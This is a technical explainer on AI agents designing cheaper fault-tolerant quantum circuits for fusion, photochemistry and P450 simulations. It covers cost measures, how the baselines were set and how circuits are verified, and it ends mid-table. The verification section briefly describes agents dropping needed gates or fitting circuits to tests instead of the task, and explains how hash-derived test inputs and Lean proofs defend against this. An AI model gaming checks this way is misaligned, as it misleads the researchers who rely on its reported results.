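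Active volume includes Clifford gates, so it can differ between circuits that have the same value on the older measure, qubits times T gates. Litinski and Nickerson compare two algorithms with 1,000 qubits and 10⁹ Toffoli gates each, one made of additions and the other of table lookups. Both have a product of 4 × 10¹². The active volume is 5.5 × 10¹⁰ for the additions and 8.0 × 10¹¹ for the lookups, almost 15 times as much, because a lookup uses many CNOTs to write out its result. In the P450 circuit, the agents replaced lookups with operations that consist mostly of CNOTs. The old lookups also contained many CNOTs, so the active volume could have gone up or down.

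In *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization*, Caesura, Cortes and colleagues (2025) compared two earlier P450 circuits, one of them their own, by both the product and active volume. Switching to an active-volume machine made the older circuit about 25 times faster without any change to the algorithm. Their own circuit had 999 qubits instead of 1,357 and 1.7 × 10⁹ Toffoli gates instead of 7.8 × 10⁹. Its product was 6.2 times smaller and its active volume about 7.0 times smaller. The two measures agreed well in this case, but one pair of related circuits is limited evidence.

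Quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes also reduce the burden of idle qubits. They store many logical qubits in a shared block and need fewer physical qubits for each, but most require connections between distant qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues name these codes and Active Volume as cases in which the product of qubits and T gates does not match the resources a machine needs.

The agents' gains could be larger if storage took fewer resources, because the agents could reduce only the number of ancillas, not the number of qubits that hold the simulated particles. If storage took no resources and only the ancillas counted, the reduction for fusion would rise from 11.8-fold to about 40-fold. The reduction would be about 11-fold for photochemistry and about 2.9-fold for P450. No real machine would match this extreme case, since the particles' qubits also take part in operations.

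### Clifford gates and distance on a flat chip

Huggins and colleagues, at Google Quantum AI, built their cost model because they considered T counts misleading for early error-corrected machines. Four of them also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which has 25 authors. The cost model assumes the machine makes magic states by cultivation and carries out Clifford gates directly. A CNOT then takes an amount of space and time that grows with the distance between its two qubits. On a square grid of 4,338 logical qubits, a CNOT from one side to the other needs a path about 66 patches long.

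They tried the model on Hamming weight phasing, a trick for applying the same rotation to many qubits. The circuit counts how many of the qubits are 1, writes the count into a small register and rotates only that register. For 121 qubits, this cuts the number of T gates by a factor of 3.8, from about 2,178 to 576, but requires 123 extra qubits. In the full model, the workspace the operations take up falls by a factor of 3.0 at best, assuming distance has no effect. With the layout Huggins and colleagues generated, it rises by about 10%.

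Multiplying the T count by the number of qubits corrects part of the error, because the product includes the extra ancillas that the T count ignores. The circuit grows from 121 qubits to 244, so the product falls by a factor of about 1.9, which is within the range that the fuller model gives. Like the T count, the product is the same for a good layout as for a bad one.

The fuller model predicted the length of two hand-optimised simulations to within 13–24%, but overestimated compact arithmetic circuits by more than a factor of two. Huggins and colleagues trust it more for comparing similar circuits than for absolute figures. They designed it for circuits small enough to use cultivated magic states without further purification, which excludes the fusion and photochemistry circuits.

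### Would another weighting change the results?

Shirobokov and colleagues expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on early machines, so a saving in qubits may deserve more weight than the product gives it. They generally answer questions about weighting by pointing out that all three simulations reduced both the number of qubits and the number of T gates. The arcsin circuit also reduced both. Such a reduction is an improvement under any formula that rises with both numbers. The last column of the table shows one alternative to the product, which squares the number of qubits.

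| Problem | T gates, baseline → new | Reduction in T gates | Reduction in qubits | Reduction in qubits × T gates | Reduction in qubits² × T gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin | 4.41 × 10⁵ → 3.70 × 10³ | 119× | 2.45× | over 290× | about 715× |
| Fusion stopping power | 9.59 × 10¹¹ → 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 9.1× | 1.30× | 11.8× | 15.4× |
| Photochemistry | 8.04 × 10¹¹ → 1.00 × 10¹¹ | 8.0× | 1.03× | 8.22× | 8.4× |
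| Cytochrome P450 | 2.26 × 10⁹ → 1.31 × 10⁹ | 1.7× | 1.44× | 2.49× | 3.6× |

The answer is correct, but the size of the gains depends heavily on how qubits and T gates are weighted. Most of the reduction in every row comes from using fewer T gates. If only qubits mattered, the order of the three simulations would change, with P450 first and photochemistry last. The photochemistry circuit saves only 165 of 6,198 qubits, and it could not have saved many more because 5,616 of the qubits hold the particles.

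The argument also depends on the baselines being fixed, but someone who cared mainly about qubits would have built the older circuits differently too. Shirobokov and colleagues chose the settings of the P450 baseline to give the lowest product, and for photochemistry they kept the published number of qubits. A modest redesign of the older photochemistry circuit might save 165 qubits by adding some gates, and the agents' circuit would then no longer be better in both qubits and gates.

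For P450, the published circuit has more qubits than the updated baseline but fewer T gates, about 1.96 × 10⁹ in total. The agents' circuit has fewer T gates than either, but its advantage over the published circuit is a factor of 1.5, smaller than the 1.7 in the table.

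## How whole simulations are costed and how the figures to beat were set, 2017–2026

A simulation's T count is its number of walk steps times the T gates per step. Both factors depend on how the designer writes the system's energy operator, or Hamiltonian (H), which adds up every contribution to the energy, such as the motion of each particle and the attraction or repulsion between each pair of particles. Energies here are in hartrees (1 Ha is about 27.2 electronvolts).

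### The walk step and λ

A circuit can't apply H directly, because gates keep the total probability at 1 and H generally does not. The designer therefore writes H as a weighted sum of operations that a circuit can apply, H = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …, with positive weights. The sum of the weights is λ. Rubin, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design*, use a walk step with four parts:

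1. PREPARE puts some ancillas into a superposition of term numbers, in which term k has the amplitude √(αₖ/λ).
2. SELECT applies Uₖ to the simulated system wherever the ancillas hold the number k.
3. The circuit undoes PREPARE. In the part of the state where the ancillas have all returned to 0, the net effect on the system is H/λ.
4. A reflection changes the sign of the rest of the state, where at least one ancilla is not 0.

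For example, the one-qubit Hamiltonian H = 3Z + 4X has energies 5 and −5. Its weights are 3 and 4, so λ = 7. PREPARE puts one ancilla into the state √(3/7)|0⟩ + √(4/7)|1⟩, and SELECT applies Z or X depending on the ancilla. The whole step then turns the state through an angle θ, where cos θ = E/λ. This angle is about 44.4 degrees for energy 5 and 135.6 degrees for energy −5. Every repetition turns the state through the same angle again, and that angle determines the energy.

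λ depends on how the designer splits H. The combination (3Z + 4X)/5 is a valid gate, so H can also be written as a single term with weight 5. That lowers λ from 7 to 5 and cuts the number of steps by 29%. But Z and X are Clifford gates and the combined gate is not, so each step now takes more T gates. Much of the work on these algorithms goes into finding a split that lowers λ without making each step too large.

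### The number of steps

In a simulation over a time t, the part of the state with energy E has to pick up the factor e^(−iEt), which equals e^(−iλt cos θ). A standard formula, the Jacobi–Anger expansion, turns this factor into a sum of terms e^(inθ), one for every whole number n. A circuit can produce the term e^(inθ) with n walk steps, and the coefficients become negligible once n is somewhat larger than λt. The circuit therefore needs about λt steps, with small rotations between them to set the coefficients. This method is known as quantum signal processing. For an error of at most ε, Shirobokov and colleagues use this step count for the fusion baseline:

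N = λt + (3^(2/3)/2) · (λt)^(1/3) · (log₂(1/ε))^(2/3)

The second term is the number of steps added to reach the required accuracy, and it is a very small share of the total in a large simulation. When λt is 17 million and ε is 0.01, it adds about 950 steps.

To find an energy instead of simulating a system over time, a chemist can measure θ directly with phase estimation. After N steps, the typical error in θ is about π/(2N). Since E = λ cos θ, the resulting error in E can be up to λ times the error in θ. Keeping the error in E below ε therefore takes about πλ/(2ε) steps. At the usual tolerance of 0.001 Ha, every hartree of λ adds about 1,571 steps.

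### Falling estimates for the same molecule

*Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2017) gave an early and influential estimate of the computing resources needed to solve a specific chemical problem. Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues chose FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms where the enzyme nitrogenase turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, because neither experiments nor the usual computational methods had explained how the reaction works. FeMoco became a common benchmark, and cytochrome P450 later became another. The P450 estimates show how far the required resources can fall for the same molecule.

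| P450 circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × T gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older circuit used for comparison by Caesura and colleagues | 1,357 | 7.8 × 10⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹³ |
| Caesura and colleagues, 2025 | 999 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 6.8 × 10¹² |
| Low and colleagues, 2025 | 1,150 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.26 × 10¹² |
| DeepMind's updated baseline, 2026 | 481 | 5.65 × 10⁸ | 1.09 × 10¹² |

The cost had already fallen by a factor of about 39 before the agents' circuit lowered it further. Caesura and colleagues reduced it largely by splitting the energy operator in a better way. Guang Hao Low and colleagues added spectral amplification, which shifts the energy scale so that the energies of interest lie near the bottom of the range, where cos θ is close to −1 and hardly changes with θ. A given error in θ then causes a much smaller error in the energy. Their λ is about 97 Ha, but their circuit needs only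 as many steps as the simple formula gives for a λ of 33 Ha.

DeepMind did not let the agents continue along the first of these routes. The problem statement fixed how the P450 energy operator is split, so any gain had to come from the circuit and not from a different description of the molecule. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that this ruled out the kind of advance behind the recent gains. The restriction may be one reason P450 has the smallest reduction of the three simulations.

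### The fusion baseline

The fusion simulation follows one alpha particle and 218 electrons through a box of hydrogen about 0.7 nanometres wide, with 216 fixed protons. Whenever the alpha particle leaves the box, it re-enters on the opposite side. The circuit stores the momentum of each moving particle as three whole numbers, with 6 qubits per number for an electron and 8 for the alpha particle. These numbers take up 3 × (218 × 6 + 8) = 3,948 of the 5,650 qubits in the circuit by Rubin and colleagues.

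Their λ is 1,744,784 Ha, mostly because there are so many pairs of particles. Each of the 47,088 electron–proton pairs and 23,653 electron–electron pairs adds 22.53 Ha, and together they make up 91% of λ. Each walk step takes 24,980 Toffoli gates. By Rubin and colleagues' formula, about 16,600 of these swap the selected particles into a fixed set of working qubits and back.

The simulated times are very short. They run from 1 to 10 atomic units, and 10 atomic units are about a quarter of a femtosecond (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). The average is 5.5, which leads to the baseline as follows:

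1. λ times 5.5 is about 9,596,000. The accuracy term adds roughly 750 steps, so an average run has 9.60 × 10⁶ walk steps.
2. At 24,980 Toffoli gates per step, the run takes 2.40 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates.
3. At four T gates per Toffoli gate, that is 9.59 × 10¹¹ T gates.
4. Multiplying by 5,650 qubits gives 5.42 × 10¹⁵.

Each run gives only one random reading of the alpha particle's kinetic energy. Rubin and colleagues find how quickly the particle slows down by taking 50 readings at each of ten times and fitting a line through the averages. The full calculation therefore takes 500 runs and has a total cost of 2.71 × 10¹⁸. The agents' circuit also needs 500 runs, so the 11.8-fold reduction in cost applies to both the average run and the full calculation.

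DeepMind calculated the 5.42 × 10¹⁵ figure from a formula and parameters in the journal version of June 2024. For the same method, the preprint of August 2023 lists a total of 1.992 × 10¹⁷ Toffoli gates for the 500 runs, where DeepMind gets 1.20 × 10¹⁴. The preprint's total doesn't follow from its own inputs. Its formula for the number of steps has an extra factor of two, which later work removed, but even with that factor the listed λ and gates per step give only about 2.4 × 10¹⁴. DeepMind's figure is much closer to this than the preprint's total is, and it is also harder to beat. The agents' reduction would have been nearly 20,000-fold against the preprint's total.

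Which older method is best also depends on the figure used for quantum signal processing. Rubin and colleagues estimated the gate count of a second approach, a product formula, which alternates between short stretches of motion and short stretches of interaction. A run needs about 2,900 time steps, each taking almost a billion Toffoli gates, so 500 runs take 1.40 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates. This is far below the preprint's figure for quantum signal processing but 11.7 times DeepMind's figure for it, so Shirobokov and colleagues did not use the product formula as their baseline. If they had, the reduction would have been about 150-fold.

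Rubin and colleagues suspected that their product-formula estimate was too high, partly because they had measured the formula's error only in systems of two to four electrons. A better measurement alone would probably not make the formula competitive. They used an eighth-order formula, in which the number of steps grows only with the eighth root of the error constant, so the constant would have to be about 350 million times smaller to close an 11.7-fold gap. A more efficient way of calculating the interactions could still help, since that calculation makes up most of each step.

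### The photochemistry baseline

Matthew Pocrnic and colleagues published the original photochemistry estimate in February 2026. The molecule, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, has 47 nuclei and 187 electrons. Most chemical simulations hold the nuclei still or treat them as classical objects, but after a molecule absorbs light, its nuclei and electrons can move on similar timescales. This simulation therefore treats all 234 particles as quantum objects. It stores each particle's position in 24 qubits, 5,616 in total, and ancillas bring the published circuit to 6,198 qubits. The circuit takes 2.73 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates to simulate one femtosecond, for a cost of 6.77 × 10¹⁵.

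Shirobokov and colleagues lowered this to 4.98 × 10¹⁵ by using fewer walk steps, without changing the step itself. The original estimate used about 1.36 × λt steps. The factor 1.36, or e/2, came from a loose upper bound on the size of the coefficients in the Jacobi–Anger expansion. That bound guarantees that the nth coefficient is small only when n is larger than about 1.36 × λt, although the coefficients actually become small soon after n passes λt. In August 2026, Pocrnic and Danial Motlagh proved a tighter bound. Their paper did not apply it to this molecule, but DeepMind did, which reduced the number of steps from 12,136,779 to 8,930,416 and the total cost by about a quarter.

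The older circuit also has a looser guarantee of accuracy. Its estimate covers only the part of the output in which the ancillas return to 0, while the agents' circuit has to keep the error of the whole output below 0.01. By that stricter standard, the older circuit's error is guaranteed only to stay within about 0.041. The difference hardly affects the comparison, because the entire accuracy term contributes on the order of a thousand steps out of 8.9 million.

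### The P450 baseline

Shirobokov and colleagues made larger revisions to the P450 estimate by Low and colleagues. The table shows how these revisions halve the estimated cost. The third row's cost and the approximate entries follow from the other published figures.

| Stage | Walk steps | Toffoli gates per step | Qubits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate, lowest energy only | 51,510 | 9,535 | 1,150 | 2.26 × 10¹² |
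| All energies within 0.1 Ha of the lowest | 51,948 | 9,535 | 1,150 | 2.28 × 10¹² |
| Corrected and tightened energy bounds | about 49,060 | 9,535 | 1,150 | about 2.15 × 10¹² |
| Shorter rotation angles, phase-estimation qubits included | about 49,060 | about 9,500 | 1,052 | 1.97 × 10¹² |
| Newer methods of saving qubits | about 49,060 | 11,517 | 481 | 1.09 × 10¹² |

In the second row, DeepMind made the task slightly harder by requiring one circuit to work for every energy level within 0.1 Ha of the lowest. It did this because a circuit that only had to give the lowest energy could contain no gates and always return a number that chemists had calculated beforehand.

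The third row corrects a mismatch in the published estimate. The number of steps depends on the gap between the energies of interest and a lower limit, but the published estimate used slightly different versions of the energy operator for the two, which made the gap about 0.6 Ha too large. DeepMind used the same version for both, along with a tighter upper limit on the lowest energy.

Each walk step loads 57 rotation angles. Following suggestions by Caesura and colleagues, DeepMind also shortened each angle from 15 bits to 13, which saves 114 qubits, and added the 16 qubits that phase estimation needs. The largest saving came from a May 2026 paper by Low and colleagues on denser layouts for the surface code. The paper describes ways to reuse qubits within the circuit, such as loading the angles in batches.

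### How much the revisions matter

| Simulation | Cost before revision | Baseline used | Reduction from the cost before revision | Reduction from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion stopping power | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 11.8× | 11.8× |
| Photochemistry | 6.77 × 10¹⁵ | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | about 11× | 8.22× |
| Cytochrome P450 | 2.26 × 10¹² | 1.09 × 10¹² | about 5× | 2.49× |

Compared with the published figures, the agents' circuits would show reductions of 11-fold for photochemistry and 5-fold for P450. The revised figures account for improvements that people had already found, so those improvements are not credited to the agents.

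For the fusion baseline, by contrast, Shirobokov and colleagues used the published formula and parameters without adding later ways of saving gates or qubits. Rubin and colleagues described their study as the first analysis, to their knowledge, of a practically relevant simulation of quantum dynamics, and they expected further improvements. Researchers had already optimised the P450 simulation several times. Some of the difference between an 11.8-fold and a 2.49-fold reduction may therefore reflect how much earlier work had gone into each problem.

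Some of the people who chose the baselines had also co-written the earlier work. Nicholas Rubin, Tanuj Khattar and Ryan Babbush co-wrote both the fusion study and the DeepMind paper. Low co-wrote the DeepMind paper and two papers behind the P450 baseline: the 2025 estimate and the 2026 paper on surface-code layouts. They knew the older circuits well enough to find mistakes and apply recent improvements, but no outside group set the figures to beat.

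The older figures are also less complete than the new ones. Rubin and colleagues counted only the leading contributions to the number of Toffoli gates, and the P450 baseline leaves out the T gates used to approximate rotations. The agents had to count every T gate in their circuits. This puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison, though probably a small one, because the omitted items are small parts of a walk step.

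### Costs outside the estimates

All three estimates leave out the preparation of the starting state. For fusion this seems reasonable, because the number of gates needed to prepare the electrons grows roughly with the number of electrons times the number of possible momenta, which is about 5 × 10⁷, while the baseline run takes 2.4 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates. That figure is for an approximate state, because preparing the exact state of hot, dense hydrogen is probably exponentially hard even for a quantum computer. Rubin and colleagues therefore start from a simpler model in which each electron responds to the average effect of the others.

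Simulating P450 takes more runs if the starting state is imperfect, because phase estimation returns the lowest energy only with a probability equal to the squared overlap between the starting state and the true lowest-energy state. If that probability is 50%, it takes two runs on average to get the lowest energy once, and if it is 1%, it takes 100. Each run needs a newly prepared starting state. The published P450 estimate is for a single run that starts in exactly the true lowest-energy state.

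Extra runs multiply the resources used by the old and new circuits by the same factor, so they don't change the reduction. Preparing the state adds the same amount to both, which makes the reduction smaller. For example, if it took as many resources as one run of the agents' P450 circuit, the reduction would fall from 2.49-fold to about 1.7-fold.

The estimates also exclude readout, the operations that extract the result at the end. For photochemistry, Shirobokov and colleagues cite work in which simulating the molecule over time takes orders of magnitude more resources than preparing its initial state. But their figure covers one run of one femtosecond, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the simulated time, so 100 femtoseconds would take about 100 times as many gates. A chemist would probably also need many runs to measure anything of interest.

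The number of runs is uncertain for fusion as well. Rubin and colleagues found that between 10 and 1,000 readings could be needed at each time, depending on the required accuracy and the particle's speed. They expected 10 to 100 to be enough in practice and used 50. They did not directly test how much the electrons' random thermal motion adds to the spread of the readings, and left this for later work.

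Quantum signal processing also needs a list of angles for the small rotations between steps, which an ordinary computer has to calculate beforehand. Nobody has done this for either photochemistry circuit. The older one would need about 8.9 million angles and the agents' circuit about 3.3 million. The calculation should be possible, because there is a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the list, but the count does not include this computing time.

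### Ordinary computers and the P450 benchmark

The P450 benchmark is a simplified model of Compound I, the short-lived form of the enzyme that attacks a drug molecule. It includes only 63 of the enzyme's electrons and 58 of its orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. Chemists want to know the order of Compound I's lowest energy levels, which differ in the number of unpaired electrons, because the order affects how the enzyme reacts.

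The 58-orbital P450 model was once a plausible candidate for a calculation that only a quantum computer could do. The main classical competitor is the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which represents a quantum state as a chain of linked tables and improves them one after another. It works well if the parts of the system are not too strongly entangled. In *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method* (2024), Menczer, Xantheas and colleagues ran DMRG on the P450 model and on FeMoco, using a single computer with several graphics processors, and it ran about 80 times faster than on a 128-core processor. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, DMRG calculations now converge for the P450 model, meaning that more computing no longer changes the answer appreciably.

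The chemical question is still open because the model is too small. The two lowest levels, with one and three unpaired electrons, are less than 0.001 Ha apart, and the orbitals left out of the model shift the energies by more than this gap. A quantum computer running the agents' circuit would have the same problem. Its permitted error of 0.001 Ha is also too large to separate these two levels, but small enough to distinguish them from a third level about 0.075 Ha higher.

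An ordinary computer has also solved the 76-orbital FeMoco model used in most quantum resource estimates, according to *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026). Chemical accuracy is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 0.0016 Ha.

Shirobokov and colleagues keep P450 as a benchmark because most earlier estimates use it, which makes circuits easy to compare. That is a good reason to use it for measuring progress in circuit design, but the 2.49-fold reduction does not bring a quantum computer closer to an answer that chemists lack. The team expects the reduction to carry over to models with more orbitals, which might be able to settle the order of the levels. Someone would first have to estimate the resources those larger models need, and ordinary computers may have improved further by then.

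There is a stronger case that the fusion and photochemistry problems need a quantum computer. Rubin and colleagues chose dynamics partly because the lowest-energy states of many molecules have limited entanglement, which classical methods can exploit. Systems far from equilibrium may have less of this structure. Classical calculations of stopping power in hot, dense matter already use hundreds of millions of processor hours a year, even though they treat each electron as moving in the average field of the others. There is no known way to improve them step by step towards the exact answer with a manageable amount of computing.

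## Checking circuits that no machine can run, 2026

An AI agent can propose new circuits much faster than people can check them, so it needs an automatic way to reject circuits that give wrong answers. The easiest way to lower a gate count is to leave out a gate that the circuit needs. No quantum computer can run the candidates. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary computer can check a general circuit only up to about 40 qubits. The smallest of DeepMind's circuits has 100. Researchers therefore either restrict the search to circuits that an ordinary computer can test, or require a mathematical proof with every circuit.

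### Circuits that an ordinary computer can follow

The testable kind are called kickmix circuits. Ryan Babbush and colleagues introduced them in March 2026 in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. The researchers had designed circuits for breaking a widely used form of cryptography and did not want to publish them, so they released a test program and a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that the circuits had passed the tests without revealing the circuits themselves.

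*ECDSA.Fail* (2026), a paper about a public contest that grew out of this work, lists the three kinds of operation that a kickmix circuit may contain:

- gates that only rearrange bits, such as X, CNOT and Toffoli
- gates that leave the bits alone and change only the phase, such as Z, CZ and its three-qubit version, CCZ
- the erasure step from Gidney's AND, which consists of an H gate, a measurement and a phase correction that depends on the outcome.

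None of these operations leaves a definite string of bits in a superposition. If 100 qubits start as 100 definite bits, they are still 100 definite bits after every operation, with one phase for the whole string. An ordinary computer can easily keep track of that. The drawback is that a designer can use an H gate only in the erasure step.

A quantum circuit acts on each part of a superposition separately, so if it produces the right bits and phase for every definite input, it is also right for every superposition of those inputs. Tests on definite inputs have to check the phase because a wrong sign is unobservable for a single input but changes which amplitudes cancel in a superposition.

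For example, the following circuit uses one ancilla to flip t if x and y are both 1. The table shows a run with the input x = 1, y = 1, t = 0 in which the measurement gives 1.

| Step | x | y | Ancilla | t | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Toffoli writes the AND of x and y into the ancilla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | + |
| CNOT from the ancilla to t | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | + |
| H and measurement on the ancilla, outcome 1, then reset | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | − |
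| CZ on x and y, because the outcome was 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | + |

If the designer forgot the CZ, all the bits would still be right, but for this input the sign would be wrong whenever the measurement gave 1. The test program picks the outcome at random, so it would catch the error in half of the tests with x = y = 1, or one in eight tests overall. The chance of the faulty circuit passing 100 random tests would be about two in a million.

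### What a sample of tests can establish

If a circuit has few possible inputs, the program can test them all and determine whether the circuit is correct. Otherwise it tests a random sample. A circuit that fails a random test with probability ε passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Khattar and colleagues rule out a failure rate only if this probability is below 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. By that standard, ε is below 1% after 10,240 passes in a row and below 0.1% after 102,400. Their software ran 102,400 tests on a circuit of 86 million gates in 150 seconds on one processor core.

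An agent might also fit its circuit to the tests instead of the task. To prevent this, the program derives the test inputs from a hash of the circuit file, a digital fingerprint. Changing a single byte of the file produces a new set of tests. In a contest, the organisers also mix in a secret number so that nobody can keep making trivial changes until an easy set comes up.

Designers sometimes accept a small failure rate to save Toffoli gates, for example by leaving out the handling of a carry that almost never occurs. But the effect on a superposition can be larger than the failure rate. Khattar and colleagues prove that, for a failure rate of ε, the probabilities of later measurement results may be off by up to 2√ε, which is about 6 percentage points when ε is 0.1%.

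This may be acceptable for a routine that runs once, but not for the walk step of the agents' fusion circuit, which runs about 747,000 times and must keep the total error below 0.01. If the errors add up, each step can contribute only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, so ε would have to be below about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Showing this by the same standard as before would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ tests without a failure.

The guarantee also requires the program to choose each test input with the same probability that the input has in the algorithm's superposition. A circuit that fails for one input in a million has a 99% chance of passing 10,240 tests on inputs chosen uniformly at random. But the circuit is useless if the algorithm concentrates its amplitude on that one input, as a search algorithm might.

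The gate set is a more basic obstacle for the three scientific simulations. Their walk steps put ancillas into superpositions, and the fusion circuit also converts all the electrons from momenta to positions and back with a quantum Fourier transform, which uses many H gates. A kickmix simulator can't run such a circuit for any choice of definite input bits. Khattar and colleagues instead test the parts that consist of ordinary arithmetic and use formulas to estimate the resources needed for the rest.

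### The AI-designed circuits of October 2026

Tests of this kind were enough for several AI projects that appeared shortly before DeepMind's results. In the largest, by Gu and colleagues, Claude reduced the number of both Toffoli gates and qubits for seven of eight tasks. The tasks came from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, physics simulation and number theory. According to Anthropic, some of the new designs improved on the best published circuits by a factor of ten or more.

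*Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes how the model Claude Mythos 5 wrote Python programs that generated circuits. A separate program tracked sampled inputs through each circuit, representing each input as a string of bits and a sign. It then returned the errors and a score, and Claude revised the design. The search for one of the circuits, which adds points on an elliptic curve, ran for about 53 hours. People wrote the initial task description and occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely. Some tasks allowed a small number of failures.

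The eighth task was modular inversion, which means finding a reciprocal in arithmetic that wraps around. Modulo 7, for instance, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. An efficient classical method called divsteps takes one of several branches at each step, depending on the numbers so far. A reversible circuit has to be able to retrace those branches, and recording all of them would take too many qubits. Claude's design works out some of the earlier branches from the numbers that remain and records only those that would take many gates to recover. Gu and colleagues report a much better trade-off between Toffoli gates and qubits, and say that divsteps was previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic.

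*ECDSA.Fail* describes a contest in which a fast test helped mostly non-experts improve a quantum circuit. The contest used the test program that Babbush and colleagues had released. More than 100 people took part, most with no background in quantum computing, and with the help of AI coding agents they cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half. Khattar and colleagues have since announced a similar contest on Kaggle, with $150,000 in prizes. One of its three tasks is to calculate 1/√x, a computationally demanding part of some fusion simulations. Five of the six organizers also co-wrote the DeepMind paper.

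Marcos Crichigno and Steven Flammia described another agent-based method the same month, in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*. Shirobokov and colleagues list it among methods that work only on circuits an ordinary computer can simulate. Their own agents used kickmix tests early in the arcsin search, when a test took seconds, and switched to proofs to use gates outside the kickmix set.

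### Stating the task in Lean

A proof can cover every input and any kind of gate, but the theorem it proves has to be stated exactly. For each problem, the researchers wrote a specification as a Lean file containing definitions and two theorems. One theorem states what the circuit does and how large its error may be, and the other states its cost. The file has gaps marked with Lean's placeholder "sorry", which the agents had to fill with the number of ancillas, the circuit, a figure for the cost and the proofs of both theorems.

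The three simulations have quite different specifications:

| Simulation | What the circuit must do | For which cases | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion stopping power | Simulate the particles for 1 to 10 atomic units of time | Every arrangement of the 216 protons, and every electron state that changes sign when two electrons of the same spin trade places | 0.01 |
| Photochemistry | Simulate the molecule for one femtosecond | Every state that the 5,616 system qubits can hold | 0.01 |
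| Cytochrome P450 | Estimate an energy level | Every level within 0.1 Ha of the lowest | 0.001 Ha (root mean square) |

A proof and a set of tests differ most in the middle column. The fusion theorem covers infinitely many arrangements of the protons, because each proton can be anywhere in the box.

The error of 0.01 in the first two rows is a distance between the amplitudes of the circuit's output and those of the exact result. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, after allowing for a common phase. If this distance is at most 0.01, the probabilities for any later measurement differ from the exact ones by at most one percentage point.

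### Hoare triples and clean ancillas

The correctness theorems build on a notation called a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A triple consists of a condition that holds before a program runs, the program, and a condition that holds afterwards. For ordinary software, {n = 3} n := n + 1 {n = 4} means that if n is 3 and the program adds 1, then n is 4 at the end.

A qubit in superposition satisfies a condition such as "the qubit is 1" only to a degree, which is the probability that a measurement would confirm it. A quantum Hoare triple is true if, for every starting state, the second condition holds afterwards to at least the degree that the first condition held before. Take the triple

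{the qubit is 0} X {the qubit is 1}

and the starting state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The first condition holds to the degree |a|². The X gate swaps a and b, so the second condition then also holds to the degree |a|², and the triple is true. With an H gate in place of X it would be false, because a qubit that starts at 0 satisfies the first condition fully but ends as 1 only half of the time.

The prover in this system starts from the final condition and works backwards, finding the weakest condition before each operation that guarantees the one after it. Suppose the last gate is an H and the final condition is "the qubit is 1". A qubit in state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ before the gate will meet that condition with probability |a − b|²/2, so this is the degree to which it satisfies the condition before the gate. Only the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 satisfies it fully. Once agents have proved what a block of the circuit does,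 they can use that theorem wherever the block appears, so they do not have to work through all 10¹¹ gates one by one.

One triple is not enough to identify a gate. An X followed by a Z also turns 0 into 1, but it puts a minus sign on part of a superposition. The definition that Shirobokov and colleagues use therefore covers every possible final condition. A program carries out an operation U if its result satisfies each condition at least as often as the result of U would. It cannot satisfy a condition more often, because the opposite condition must also hold at least as often and the two probabilities add up to 1.

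Under the clean-ancilla rule in the same definition, if all the ancillas start at 0, they must all end at 0. A value left in an ancilla can change the result of later gates. Suppose a qubit is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. An H gate would return it to 0 with certainty. But if a CNOT has first copied its value into an ancilla, the two qubits are in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and the H gate turns this into (|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩)/2. Measuring the first qubit then gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, even though no gate gave it a wrong value.

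For the fusion problem, the agents had to define an exact operation W and prove that it stays within 0.01 of the ideal simulation and returns the ancillas to 0. They also had to prove that the circuit, written out in Clifford gates, T gates and measurements, performs W exactly. Errors from approximated rotations therefore count towards the 0.01.

Other groups were building similar tools in Lean at the same time. *QEDIA* proves the correctness of eleven programs, most of them for known algorithms, and some of its triples include probabilities. One proves that a circuit that repeats an operation until it works has at least a 1 − 4⁻ᴺ chance of succeeding within N attempts, or 99.9% for five attempts. AI agents wrote its library and proofs under human supervision. Lean-QuantumAlg, by Lei Zhang and colleagues, is a framework meant to let AI agents produce quantum algorithms that people can trust.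 The DeepMind team needed to prove costs as well as correctness, so its library also counts gates and qubits.

### How the library counts

The library has nine basic gates (the Clifford gates, T gates, a swap and the Toffoli gate) and tallies each type separately. In DeepMind's fault-tolerant problems, Clifford gates and measurements add nothing to the cost. If a measurement outcome decides which of two sequences of gates comes next, the library counts the one with the higher cost.

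In Lean, every object has a type, and a circuit's type includes its number of qubits. An agent can't leave an ancilla out of the total, because a gate can only act on qubits counted in the type.

A small circuit shows how the rules work. It uses two ancillas, p and q, to flip a qubit t if three other qubits, x, y and w, are all 1.

| Step | T gates |
|---|---|
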